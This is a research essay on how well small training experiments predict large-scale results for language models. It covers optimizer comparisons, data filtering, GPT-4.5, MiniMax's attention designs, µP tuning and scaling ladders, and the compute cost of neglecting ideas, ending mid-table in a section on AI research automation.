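Gains of about that size are common in research on optimizers, the algorithms that decide how each training step changes a model's parameters. For years the standard choice was AdamW, which adjusts the size of each parameter's change separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, works on a whole table of parameters at once. Any table of proposed changes, M, can be written as

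M = UΣVᵀ

U and V describe a set of directions, and Σ gives the strength of the change along each one. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, which sets all the strengths to one. If the original strengths were 10, 1 and 0.1, the first direction would dominate the training step, but Muon gives all three equal weight.

Developers have often reported that their new optimizers train models twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that these comparisons were unfair. They found that changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe for training a 100-million-parameter model could double training speed, the same gain claimed for many of the new optimizers.

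They then compared AdamW with ten rivals in models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, repeating until nothing improved. They measured a rival's gain by how many times as much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No rival had a gain above 1.4, and for the best ones, including Muon, the gain fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon averaged 67.0 on ten standard tests, and AdamW averaged 67.2. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

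Lion, which saves memory by storing less information about past training steps, was never more than 5% slower than AdamW in these tests, but it fell further behind as models grew. It is plausibly an idea that performs poorly at both small and large scales, although a model with 1.2 billion parameters is hardly large.

Under the level rule, a researcher would keep Muon at every size in the study. The slope rule would give them no reason to continue, and extending the trend would favour dropping it. Dropping it now looks like a mistake. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the gain had faded because researchers had chosen poor settings for the larger models. The best learning rate changes with a model's width, and the rule for changing it differs between optimizers. When the team used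 the right rules, Muon and two similar optimizers kept a gain of about 1.4 in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the gain quickly disappeared with the wrong rules.

Small errors matter here because loss falls slowly with compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, as large as Muon's whole advantage. Wen and colleagues thoroughly tuned models of up to about 500 million parameters, then used a formula to predict the best settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. They checked the formula at that size with a full search, but only for AdamW.

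Some of the same researchers later offered a different explanation for the shrinking gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) connects it to weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling parameters towards zero. Their alternative to weight decay fixes the overall size of each table of parameters and of each change to it. With this method, Muon needed 20–30% less text, by their measure of speed, than optimizers with ordinary weight decay in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

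Larger tests have also favoured Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models at Nvidia on up to 3 trillion tokens. The largest was a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active. Muon and SOAP, a related optimizer, consistently beat AdamW. They also kept working well when each training step processed up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Larger steps let a laboratory use more chips at once, a benefit that a test on a few chips cannot show.

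DeepSeek now uses Muon for most parts of its models because it trains them faster and more stably, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refined version and reports that the developers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3 also found the refinement useful. Together with Nvidia's comparisons, this adoption makes it hard to believe the forecast that Muon would lose to AdamW at 7 billion parameters. It does not show how large the gain is, though, and a company may keep an optimizer for its stability alone.

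### Filters that help until compute is plentiful

Filtering training text is a better example of a gain that fades, although the fading matters only at a scale nobody has reached. Developers usually discard most of the web pages they collect and train on the rest. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether filtering would still help a developer with unlimited compute.

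They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest only 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They then trained models of increasing size on each dataset for increasing lengths of time. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute.

The reversal required both a large model and long training. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign that it would ever do better when trained on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of them. At every level of compute, at least two of the other versions gave better results than the one that removed pages with a lot of repetition.

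A long training run has to repeat the filtered text many times, and the model learns less from each repetition. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can also process good and bad text in separate parts of the network, while a small one lacks the capacity. To test how much bad text a model could tolerate, they added web pages with the words in random order. The smallest model got worse, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the original text eight to one, and that run was still improving.

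*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had earlier found a similar reversal in models trained on images and captions. A filter that kept about a tenth of the data helped when compute was low but hurt when it was high, because training then had to repeat the selected examples so often.

For text, the reversal is still far off in practice. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using one of the stricter filters, and found that larger samples needed much more compute before unfiltered text did better. They estimate that a collection of 240 trillion tokens would need about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite. This estimate extrapolates to a collection 24,000 times larger than any sample they tested, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models. A developer who filters text today because it helps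 in small tests is therefore making the right decision.

A small test could have revealed the reversal, but only with the right design. A researcher who trains small models on part of a huge collection never runs out of filtered text, so the filter always looks good. Mohri and colleagues instead shrank the collection along with the compute. With their smallest sample, a billion-parameter model did better when trained on unfiltered text than on filtered text after about one pass through the unfiltered text, which takes only about 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

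### GPT-4.5, a large model that met its forecast

A large run can go as planned and still disappoint its developer. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 to test how much a bigger base model would help. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. He used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much the extra compute should improve its scores, and found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted or slightly better.

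In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* explains that GPT-4.1 matched or beat it on many important abilities at a much lower cost. The same page gives these scores, in per cent, for both models and for o3-mini, a small model trained to reason:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
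| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 36.7 | 48.1 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.0 | 54.6 | 49.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 69.5 | 66.3 | 77.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8 | 90.2 | 86.9 |

GPT-4.5 was slightly better than GPT-4.1 in science and general knowledge but much worse in mathematics and programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which would have been a serious disappointment. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

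Testing a series of smaller models would not have prevented the disappointment with GPT-4.5, because those tests would have predicted its improvement correctly. A small test of reinforcement learning would have been more useful. OpenAI had shown with o1 in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could greatly improve mathematical reasoning, and DeepSeek's later reinforcement learning run cost less than 4% as much as its base model. A laboratory that compared the two approaches by expected gain per unit of compute would have put more into reinforcement learning before building a much larger base model. OpenAI may have committed to GPT-4.5 before it had that evidence.

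According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI shifted its focus to further training of a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary.

GPT-3 had been the same kind of bet, and its loss also followed the forecast. It succeeded partly because there was no cheaper way to get one model to do so many tasks from a few examples. By 2025, a cheaper method could provide much of what OpenAI's customers wanted from a larger model.

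### MiniMax's cheaper attention

MiniMax's attempt to replace most of the full attention in its models with linear attention is closer to a plain failure of small tests. Full attention relates every token to every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. MiniMax combined a form of linear attention with some full attention in MiniMax-Text-01 and the reasoning model that followed. *MiniMax-M1* presents the reasoning model as the first large open model of its kind. Both models have 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active.

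For its next model, M2, the company returned to full attention. Haohai Sun explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small versions of the combined design had done as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and long texts. At larger scale, the design was clearly worse at problems requiring several linked steps of reasoning. MiniMax developed a cheaper test for that weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention, but did not know whether the result would hold in an even larger model.

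The small versions only matched the baseline's scores, but they used less compute on long texts, so a researcher following the level rule would probably have kept the design. The slope rule would not have helped either, because there was no gap between the small models and the baseline that could grow. The small tests missed the design's weakness because they measured the wrong abilities. Harder reasoning problems might have exposed it earlier, but small models solve so few of them that differences are hard to detect. Sun says that as tasks get harder, the compute needed for a statistically reliable result grows enormously.

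Another MiniMax experiment shows that a test can be too small in ways other than model size. The company tried sliding-window attention, in which some layers let each token use only nearby text. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* reports that this design and full attention both scored 99 on two tests with 32,000-token texts. On a word-counting task with 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and sliding-window attention scored 72. Testing the same model on longer texts would have revealed the problem without the expense of training a larger one.

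Sun still expected efficient attention to become more useful as texts became longer, and he blamed part of the difficulty on immature software and insufficiently precise arithmetic. In 2026 VentureBeat reported that MiniMax would use a new kind of sparse attention in its next model, M3, so the first failure had not led the company to reject every form of efficient attention.

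## Predicting large-scale results from small experiments

MiniMax's small models did well on every test the company gave them, and Muon's apparent gain depended on who had tuned the comparison. Researchers who cannot pay for a large run have to design their small runs better. Judging an idea by its trend across several model sizes works only if the settings suit each size and the measurements are precise enough.

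### Microsoft's scaling ladder

Microsoft AI tests proposed changes on a scaling ladder, a family of models that share one design and differ in size. The number of layers determines almost everything else, including the width of each layer. The models range from 12 layers and 365 million active parameters to 78 layers and 35.6 billion active parameters, about the same as the finished model. Microsoft AI used only the four smallest models, with up to 2.6 billion active parameters, to compare where to put the experts.

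All the models in one experiment train on the same number of tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200 when the team is testing an architecture. At 100, training the four smallest models takes about 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP in total. That is less than 0.1% of the finished model's main training run, which took about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A researcher with 1% of the main run's compute could train all four about ten times.

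The team fits its scaling law, f(C) = A·C^(−α) + E, to the baseline's results. Solving it for compute gives the amount the baseline needs to reach any loss L:

f^(−1)(L) = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

For a new design that reaches loss L′ with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain, which the team calls efficiency gain (EG), is

EG = f^(−1)(L′) / C′

As an invented example, suppose the baseline follows f(C) = 1.5 + C^(−0.1), with C in units of 10^20 FLOP, and a new design gives these results:

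| Compute (FLOP) | Baseline's loss | New design's loss | EG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.500 | 2.474 | 1.30 |
| 10^21 | 2.294 | 2.280 | 1.20 |
| 10^22 | 2.131 | 2.125 | 1.10 |

The new design passes the level rule, but its gain falls by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in compute and would disappear at about 10^23 FLOP, far below the scale of the finished model. All of these gains come from differences in loss of about 1% or less, so the measurements must be precise enough to detect them.

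Microsoft AI warns that apparent benefits "often diminish as the compute budget increases", as the gain does in this example. Each change the team accepts becomes part of the baseline that the next idea has to beat.

Results from the ladder still have to hold for much longer training as well as for larger models, because the finished model trained on about 860 tokens per active parameter. When testing training data, the team also shrinks each source so that a small run repeats text as the full run would. Mohri and colleagues needed the same precaution to see that filtering stops helping when compute is plentiful.

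### Tuning a small model for a large one

A ladder of increasingly large models gives a fair comparison only if every model on it is well tuned, and a full search at each size would be expensive. Copying a small model's settings to a large one usually fails. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports training simple image networks with 256 to 8,192 units per layer. The best learning rate changed roughly tenfold over that range, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest.

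A tiny network shows why. Suppose it has one input x, one output and n units between them. Unit i has a weight uᵢ coming in and a weight vᵢ going out, so the output is x times the sum of all the products uᵢ·vᵢ. One training step changes each vᵢ by about θ·uᵢ, where θ depends on the learning rate and the error. This changes the output by

θ·x·(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

If the incoming weights have a typical size of 1, the sum is about n. The same step therefore moves the output 100 times as far in a network with 10,000 units as in one with 100.

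The maximal update parametrization, or µP, corrects for this. In the example, it divides the learning rate of the outgoing weights by n, so the step changes the output by about θ·x at any width. It also adjusts the starting weights and the learning rates of the other layers. A researcher can then tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one.

*Tensor Programs V* tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger model, or about 0.3% as much as training the full-size GPT-3. A researcher with 1% of the full-size model's training compute could therefore have found settings for it this way, provided they also carried over to 175 billion parameters.

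µP corrects for a model's width but not for the length of training, which also affects the best learning rate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the Korean company Kakao dealt with the two separately in *Let's Scale Step by Step*. They first adapted µP to mixture-of-experts models trained with Muon, and found that the same learning rate was best for models with 0.3 billion to 3.6 billion active parameters. They then found the best rate for small models at several training lengths, plotted rate against length on logarithmic axes, and extended the line to get a rate for 10 trillion tokens.

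Researchers used a learning rate chosen in small runs to train a model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The full run took about 98 times as much compute as the small runs. Searching over model sizes as well would have made this part of the tuning take nearly five times as much compute. The large model trained stably, but with only one run, we can't tell whether another rate would have worked better.

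µP has gaps. Kim and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed because transfer between models of different depth is unstable. That is a problem for a ladder like Microsoft's, where depth and width grow together. *Tensor Programs V* lists dropout and weight decay among the settings that do not transfer. Even so, scaling rules of this kind can change a verdict, as they did for Muon in Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

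### Measures that improve before test scores do

Multiple-choice scores can fail to show progress in small models, as happened with GPT-3's smaller versions. If three models of increasing size give the right option probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, but each gives one wrong option 40%, all three get the question wrong. Averaging the probability of the right answer over many questions shows the improvement.

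Magnusson and colleagues compared several such measures with plain accuracy, using the models they had trained on different collections of text. In most small models, the probability of the right answer predicted the better collection at least as well as any other measure. On several tests, including MMLU, probability-based measures picked the better collection in more than 80% of pairs with 0.01% of the full-size compute. On two programming tests, accuracy in small models was almost useless for choosing between collections, while probabilities picked the better one about 80% of the time. On two mathematics tests, neither measure did much better than guessing. As the small models approached full size, accuracy tended to become the better predictor.

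In most of its early tests, Microsoft AI measures a model's loss on nearly 40 sets of reference text, including private code and worked solutions to advanced mathematics problems, instead of asking it questions. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so an early mistake doesn't affect the rest of an answer. The team combines the results into one number, in which code counts for half and languages other than English for 5%.

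These weights affect which ideas look good. Adding experts helped much more on code than on non-English text, so a company that cared mainly about translation would have had much less reason to add them.

Loss is also an imperfect substitute for ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, and they confirmed this on a few easy tests. They warn that this relationship breaks when the data changes, which makes loss less reliable for choosing training data. Even with the same data, there are exceptions: Tian and colleagues' dense and mixture-of-experts models ended with almost the same loss but scored very differently on difficult reasoning tasks.

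### How often small tests pick the right winner

Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models to measure how reliable small tests are, using three random starting points for each collection and size. This took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100s, roughly eight times as many chip-hours as the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. With 2% of the compute, the small tests picked the wrong collection for about one pair in five.

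The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, but it varied greatly between tests. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave useful predictions with about a hundred-thousandth of the full compute. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave predictions little better than guessing until the models were full size. A test predicts best when different collections produce widely different scores and repeated runs on the same collection produce similar ones. Even at a billion parameters, changing the random starting point could shift scores by around two percentage points, enough to reverse a close comparison.

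In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same models with a method from human exams that estimates the difficulty of each question. The method needed only 50 questions per test for a new model. Methods based on probabilities gave the best predictions on seven of the ten tests. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the new method found no useful trend, which the researchers attribute to questions that are too similar in difficulty. The HellaSwag result is surprising because Magnusson and colleagues list HellaSwag among the tests that small models predict well. Magnusson and colleagues used every question instead of 50, which may explain the difference.

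A more serious objection is that Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every collection at a given size, whereas a laboratory would tune its large model to the text it had chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ran more than 20,000 training runs on 23 datasets and tuned the larger models separately for each dataset. They checked whether small models with 70 million to 125 million parameters produced the same ranking of the datasets. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. With learning rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model.

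The reason is easiest to see in a single training step, which changes the loss on test text by approximately

−η·g + (η²/2)·h

Here η is the learning rate, g is how well the training text teaches what the test measures, and h reflects the curvature of the loss, which makes large steps overshoot. Suppose dataset A has g = 1.0 and h = 12, and dataset B has g = 0.9 and h = 8. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more, by 0.0094 against 0.0086. At η = 0.1, B lowers it more, by 0.05 against 0.04. A very low rate makes the curvature term negligible, so the comparison depends mostly on g. Small models trained this way are poor, but comparing them ranks the datasets more accurately.

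Neither study tested models above about a billion parameters. At a much larger scale, Microsoft AI found that the ranking of two mixtures of training text reversed. One mixture was about half code, and the other had much more science and mathematics. In smaller models, the science mixture gave a lower loss on held-out science text, as the team expected. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture. Each run used about 20 trillion tokens and nearly nine times GPT-3's compute. The science mixture led at first, but about halfway through training, the code mixture reached a lower loss on the same science text.

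The team suspects two sources that contained good science but many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the other mixture. A small model may benefit from such text while a larger one runs out of new things to learn from it. A researcher testing at 10% of the compute would probably still have picked the wrong mixture for science. Microsoft AI now compares mixtures by their trend over several sizes. In its latest search, the same mixture won with 2.8 times as much compute, although that increase is small compared with the one needed to reach a full run.

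### Successive halving

A researcher with many ideas also has to divide the compute among them. One formal rule is successive halving: test every idea cheaply, keep the better half, double the compute for each survivor, and repeat. For 16 ideas, it works like this:

| Round | Ideas tested | Units of compute each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
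| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The whole process takes 64 units, while testing all 16 ideas at 8 units would take 128. If each round can continue the previous run instead of starting a larger model, the total falls to 40.

A good idea can survive some errors under this rule, because it only has to finish in the top half of each round. An idea that improves with scale is much more likely to be dropped. Suppose one idea has a gain of 0.7 at 1 unit, 0.9 at 2, 1.15 at 4 and 1.47 at 8, so it overtakes the baseline only at 4 units. If at least eight of the other ideas have gains above 0.7 at 1 unit, the researcher drops it in round one. An idea with gains of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 could reach the last round, where it only matches the baseline.

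Reserving one extra 8-unit test for a rising idea brings the total to 72 units, an increase of 12.5%. At that size, a gain of 1.47 should be easy to see. But round one tests each idea at only one size, so it doesn't show which idea is rising. To find it, the researcher could also run the eight rejected ideas at a quarter and half a unit, which takes another 6 units. If the trend is regular, the rising idea's gains at the three sizes are about 0.43, 0.55 and 0.7, and it qualifies under the slope rule. The total is then 78 units, 22% more than plain successive halving but 39% less than testing every idea at 8 units.

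Small experiments can predict large-scale results only if they are accurate enough to separate a real trend from noise. If several rejected ideas seem to improve with scale, a single reserved test may go to the wrong idea.

### Where these methods fail

Some abilities give no signal in small models. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that an ability can't be studied in models smaller than the size at which it appears. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on contest mathematics had this problem. Easier problems or probability-based measures can lower this threshold, but they didn't help with the two mathematics tests in Magnusson and colleagues' experiments. A reserved 8-unit test doesn't help either if the threshold is 20 units.

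A badly fitted curve can mislead even when every small model gives a clear result. This happened with Kaplan's advice on model size and with the forecast that mixture-of-experts models would lose their advantage. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law to independent samples of small runs. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the loss floor, which matters most in a long extrapolation, varied widely.

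Better tuning helps, but it takes compute. In one study, a scaling law fitted to runs with 256 settings at each of four sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters, accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. By the study's estimate of relative compute, such a search takes several times as much as training the 268-million-parameter model once, and about a third as much as one run at a billion parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the search would take only about 0.3% of the compute of a full run, but the researcher would have to extrapolate to a model about 300 times larger than any in the fit.

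They suggest saving compute by doing more runs at some sizes than at others. Runs at the smallest size use so little compute that a researcher can do many of them. Sizes near the middle of the range need fewer runs, because an error there barely changes the slope of the fitted line. They have not yet tried this plan.

A forecast can also be accurate enough for some purposes but not others. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a law fitted to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters. The law predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8%, which may be accurate enough to plan how much text to collect. But with a scaling exponent of 0.05, an 8% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a fivefold difference in compute, which would hide a gain like Muon's. Comparing two methods is easier if the same error affects both forecasts,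 but researchers cannot assume that it does.

Forecasts across much larger gaps in scale have succeeded. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. They add that scaling laws often fail when the training recipe changes, especially the mixture of text, and that a forecast can be confirmed only by testing it at a larger scale.

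Other problems occur only in long runs or large systems. When Khatri and colleagues compared reinforcement learning methods, they began with runs of 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours because some design choices became unstable beyond that point. A test with 1% of the compute of their largest run would have ended after 1,000 chip-hours, before the instability appeared. One of the largest Switch models was also unstable in a way that smaller ones were not.

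Conversely, a design can run badly only because the test is small. Kim and colleagues tuned their learning rate on models with fewer experts than their final model, partly because very sparse models use chips inefficiently at small sizes.

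## Estimating the cost of neglecting expensive ideas

Even well-designed small runs leave it unclear whether some ideas work. A laboratory must then pay for a larger test or drop the idea. The right choice depends on how much the idea would save, how likely it is to work, and how long the laboratory would otherwise go without it.

### When a large test pays for itself

Suppose a laboratory spends B a year on compute, and an idea would make all of its training g times cheaper. The laboratory could then get the same results for B/g, so the idea saves

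B(1 − 1/g)

each year. If a test costs a share c of the budget and the idea works with probability p, the test pays for itself within a year when

p > c / (1 − 1/g)

If a test uses 5% of the budget, its chance of success has to exceed 5.6% for a tenfold gain, 10% for a twofold gain, and 22% for a 1.3-fold gain before it can be expected to save more than it uses within a year. A 1.05-fold gain saves less than 5% of the budget, so the test would use more than it saved in that year even if success were certain.

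A tenfold gain is rare but realistic. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost far more to run. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as its base model. Measured against the base model's compute budget, such a run was worth trying if it had more than about a 4% chance of success.

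Most ideas that fail small tests have much worse odds than that. In the hypothetical field of 1,000 ideas, only about 0.6% of the rejected ideas (one in 177) would have worked. A laboratory that ran large tests on all the rejected ideas would lose money even if every success brought a tenfold gain.

Running a medium-sized test first can turn a loss into a profit. Suppose 2% of a group of ideas would bring a tenfold gain. Testing each one at 5% of the budget returns only 1.8% of the budget on average. Now suppose the laboratory first runs a test costing 0.5%, which keeps 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. The average cost per idea falls to 1.07% of the budget and the average return to 1.44%, so the programme makes money. The medium-sized test only has to improve the odds enough to justify the next step, even if it can't prove that an idea works.

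Whether a test is worth its cost also depends on which spending the idea would reduce. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. If a tenfold gain applied to those runs alone, it would save 8.6% of that budget, and the test would need a 58% chance of success to break even. A 1.3-fold gain would save 2.2%, which is less than the test costs.

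On the other hand, laboratories usually spend an efficiency gain on a better model instead of cutting their budgets. With a tenfold gain, a laboratory that spends 1B gets results that would otherwise cost 10B. It had chosen not to spend the extra 9B, so the gain is probably worth less than that to the laboratory, but it could easily be worth more than the 0.9B in the formula.

Rivals also benefit if the idea gets out. If one of ten equal-sized laboratories pays to test a tenfold improvement and all ten adopt it when it works, the test breaks even at a 0.6% chance of success for the field and 5.6% for the laboratory that paid. Some tests are therefore worth running for the field but not for any single company.

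### Delay or permanent loss

These calculations cover one year of savings. A test gains only six months of savings if a rival would have found the idea six months later, and much more if nobody would have found it for many years. If neglect delays an idea by D years and the budget stays constant, the loss is about D·B(1 − 1/g). The required chance of success for a test costing 5% of the budget then changes as follows.

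| Gain | Delay of 6 months | 1 year | 3.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 1.3 | 43% | 22% | 6.6% |

The last column shows how long a researcher who rations compute might have to wait for more. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If test budgets grew at that rate, a researcher who now has enough compute for 1% of a decisive run would have enough for the whole run in about 3.3 years. If they grew only as fast as the compute that a dollar buys, about 1.3-fold a year by Barnett's figure, the wait would be nearly 18 years.

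Growing compute also makes a neglected idea easier to notice, as Forethought illustrated with the badly built transformer. With the exponents from the earlier example of crossing curves, a year's 4.1-fold increase in compute raises the gain by about a third. An idea with a gain of 1.1 this year, which could easily be mistaken for noise, would have a gain of about 1.5 next year and 2.6 after three years.

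Forethought points out that a late discovery of this kind also brings a larger gain. An idea that triples efficiency at every scale gives the same gain whenever someone finds it, but a scale-dependent idea might multiply efficiency by 3 today and by 100 at some future scale. The loss from delay therefore starts small and increases each year, as both the gain and the budget grow.

*AI 2040*, one proposal for slowing AI, would raise the largest training runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs would keep making overlooked ideas more obvious. By the same reasoning, limiting the size of training runs would slow progress more than earlier estimates implied.

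The argument holds only if somebody keeps trying the neglected idea as compute grows. Nobody would have discovered reinforcement learning for reasoning just by pretraining larger models, but larger base models made it much easier to show that the method worked. If DeepSeek and OpenAI had both dropped the idea, another group would probably have tried it once strong base models were free to download. An idea is more likely to be lost permanently if the whole field stops increasing its compute, or if it builds its chips and software around a rival method, as Hooker warns.

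### Progress with compute held fixed

Nobody can rerun the history of AI with less compute, so the closest thing to a measurement is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of how much the innovations of 2012 to 2023 help at different scales. At 10^16 FLOP, these innovations could give only about a 20-fold gain, compared with about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute. Over eleven years, that averages 31% a year at the small scale and 2.1-fold a year at the large one. Gundlach and colleagues note that Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would have given about 32-fold in ten years, so a researcher who stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have gained less from better algorithms than from better hardware.

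Forethought drew a similar conclusion from an earlier version of the paper, which had larger estimates and covered 2017 to 2025. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of the remaining progress came from the switch to the transformer.

The gap between 20 and 3,360 is an imperfect measure of the loss from neglecting expensive ideas because it mixes two losses. Researchers with little compute might fail to find an idea, or they might know the idea and be unable to use it at the scale where it helps most. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the value, at two scales, of a single list of innovations found while compute was growing fast. If researchers had stayed at 10^16 FLOP, they might never have found some of those innovations, so 20-fold may be too high. But they would also have looked harder for ideas that help small models,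 which they had less reason to do as compute grew, so 20-fold may be too low.

Rationing tests is also different from having little compute overall. A laboratory could limit each test to 1% of full scale and still train its final model at full size, so it would get the full benefit of every idea that passed. The transformer, which accounts for 72% of Gundlach and colleagues' total gain, measured in logarithms, would have passed even at a limit of 0.1%. The correction to the balance between model size and training text, which accounts for another 16%, could also have been found under the 1% limit. Judging by this list, the field would have lost very little by rationing tests. However, the list leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning and counts no gain from GPT-3, whose value did not come from efficiency.

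Other measurements suggest that progress at modest scale can be fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. None of this gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, since GPT-2 was already a transformer. Part of it may come from faster code, which FLOP counts don't measure. In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to a study that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

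Both figures measure how far researchers reduced the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. But those researchers had far more compute than the ones who trained GPT-2 or AlexNet, and could use ideas that others had proved in larger models. The figures therefore don't show how quickly a field without that compute would have found the same improvements.

### What this implies for an intelligence explosion

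The loss from neglecting expensive ideas matters most for predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. In the software-only version, the supply of chips stays fixed, so AI researchers would have to ration compute no matter how many there were.

Forethought thinks the evidence on scale-dependent ideas supports arguments both against and for an explosion. If progress at fixed compute was slower in the past than people believed, it will probably be slower in the future too, which makes an explosion less likely. But if different ideas become useful at each new level of compute, the past is also a poorer guide to the future. An explosion that began when the largest runs used 10^32 FLOP might find many ideas that would be useless at 10^27. This second argument is weaker, because it gives a reason to be uncertain about how many ideas remain undiscovered but no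 evidence that there are many.

Cunningham and colleagues show with a simple formula how a shortage of compute could stop such a process. Economists usually treat an AI system's capability C as the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T, so better algorithms can always make up for missing compute. As an extreme alternative, they suggest

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, and getting the rest of the benefit requires more compute.

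They also give the best reason to doubt that the real world is like this. Laboratories may have found so many ideas that favour large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. A laboratory with little compute has no incentive to look for such ideas and could not confirm them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for ideas that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. Nobody knows how many ideas for improving small training runs remain, because the best-funded laboratories have had little need to look for them.

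On present data, Cunningham and colleagues doubt that AI progress is accelerating under its own power. Using Epoch AI's index of AI capability, they calculate that this would require each extra point to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. That works out to 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high, though they expect the gain per point to keep rising. Their 15% threshold assumes that better algorithms are worth as much at small scale as at large scale, and they acknowledge that Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict this.

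### Many AI researchers and a fixed supply of chips

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland approached the same question by imagining companies that differ in labour but not in total compute. They measured compute in H100-years, where one H100-year is one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
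| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
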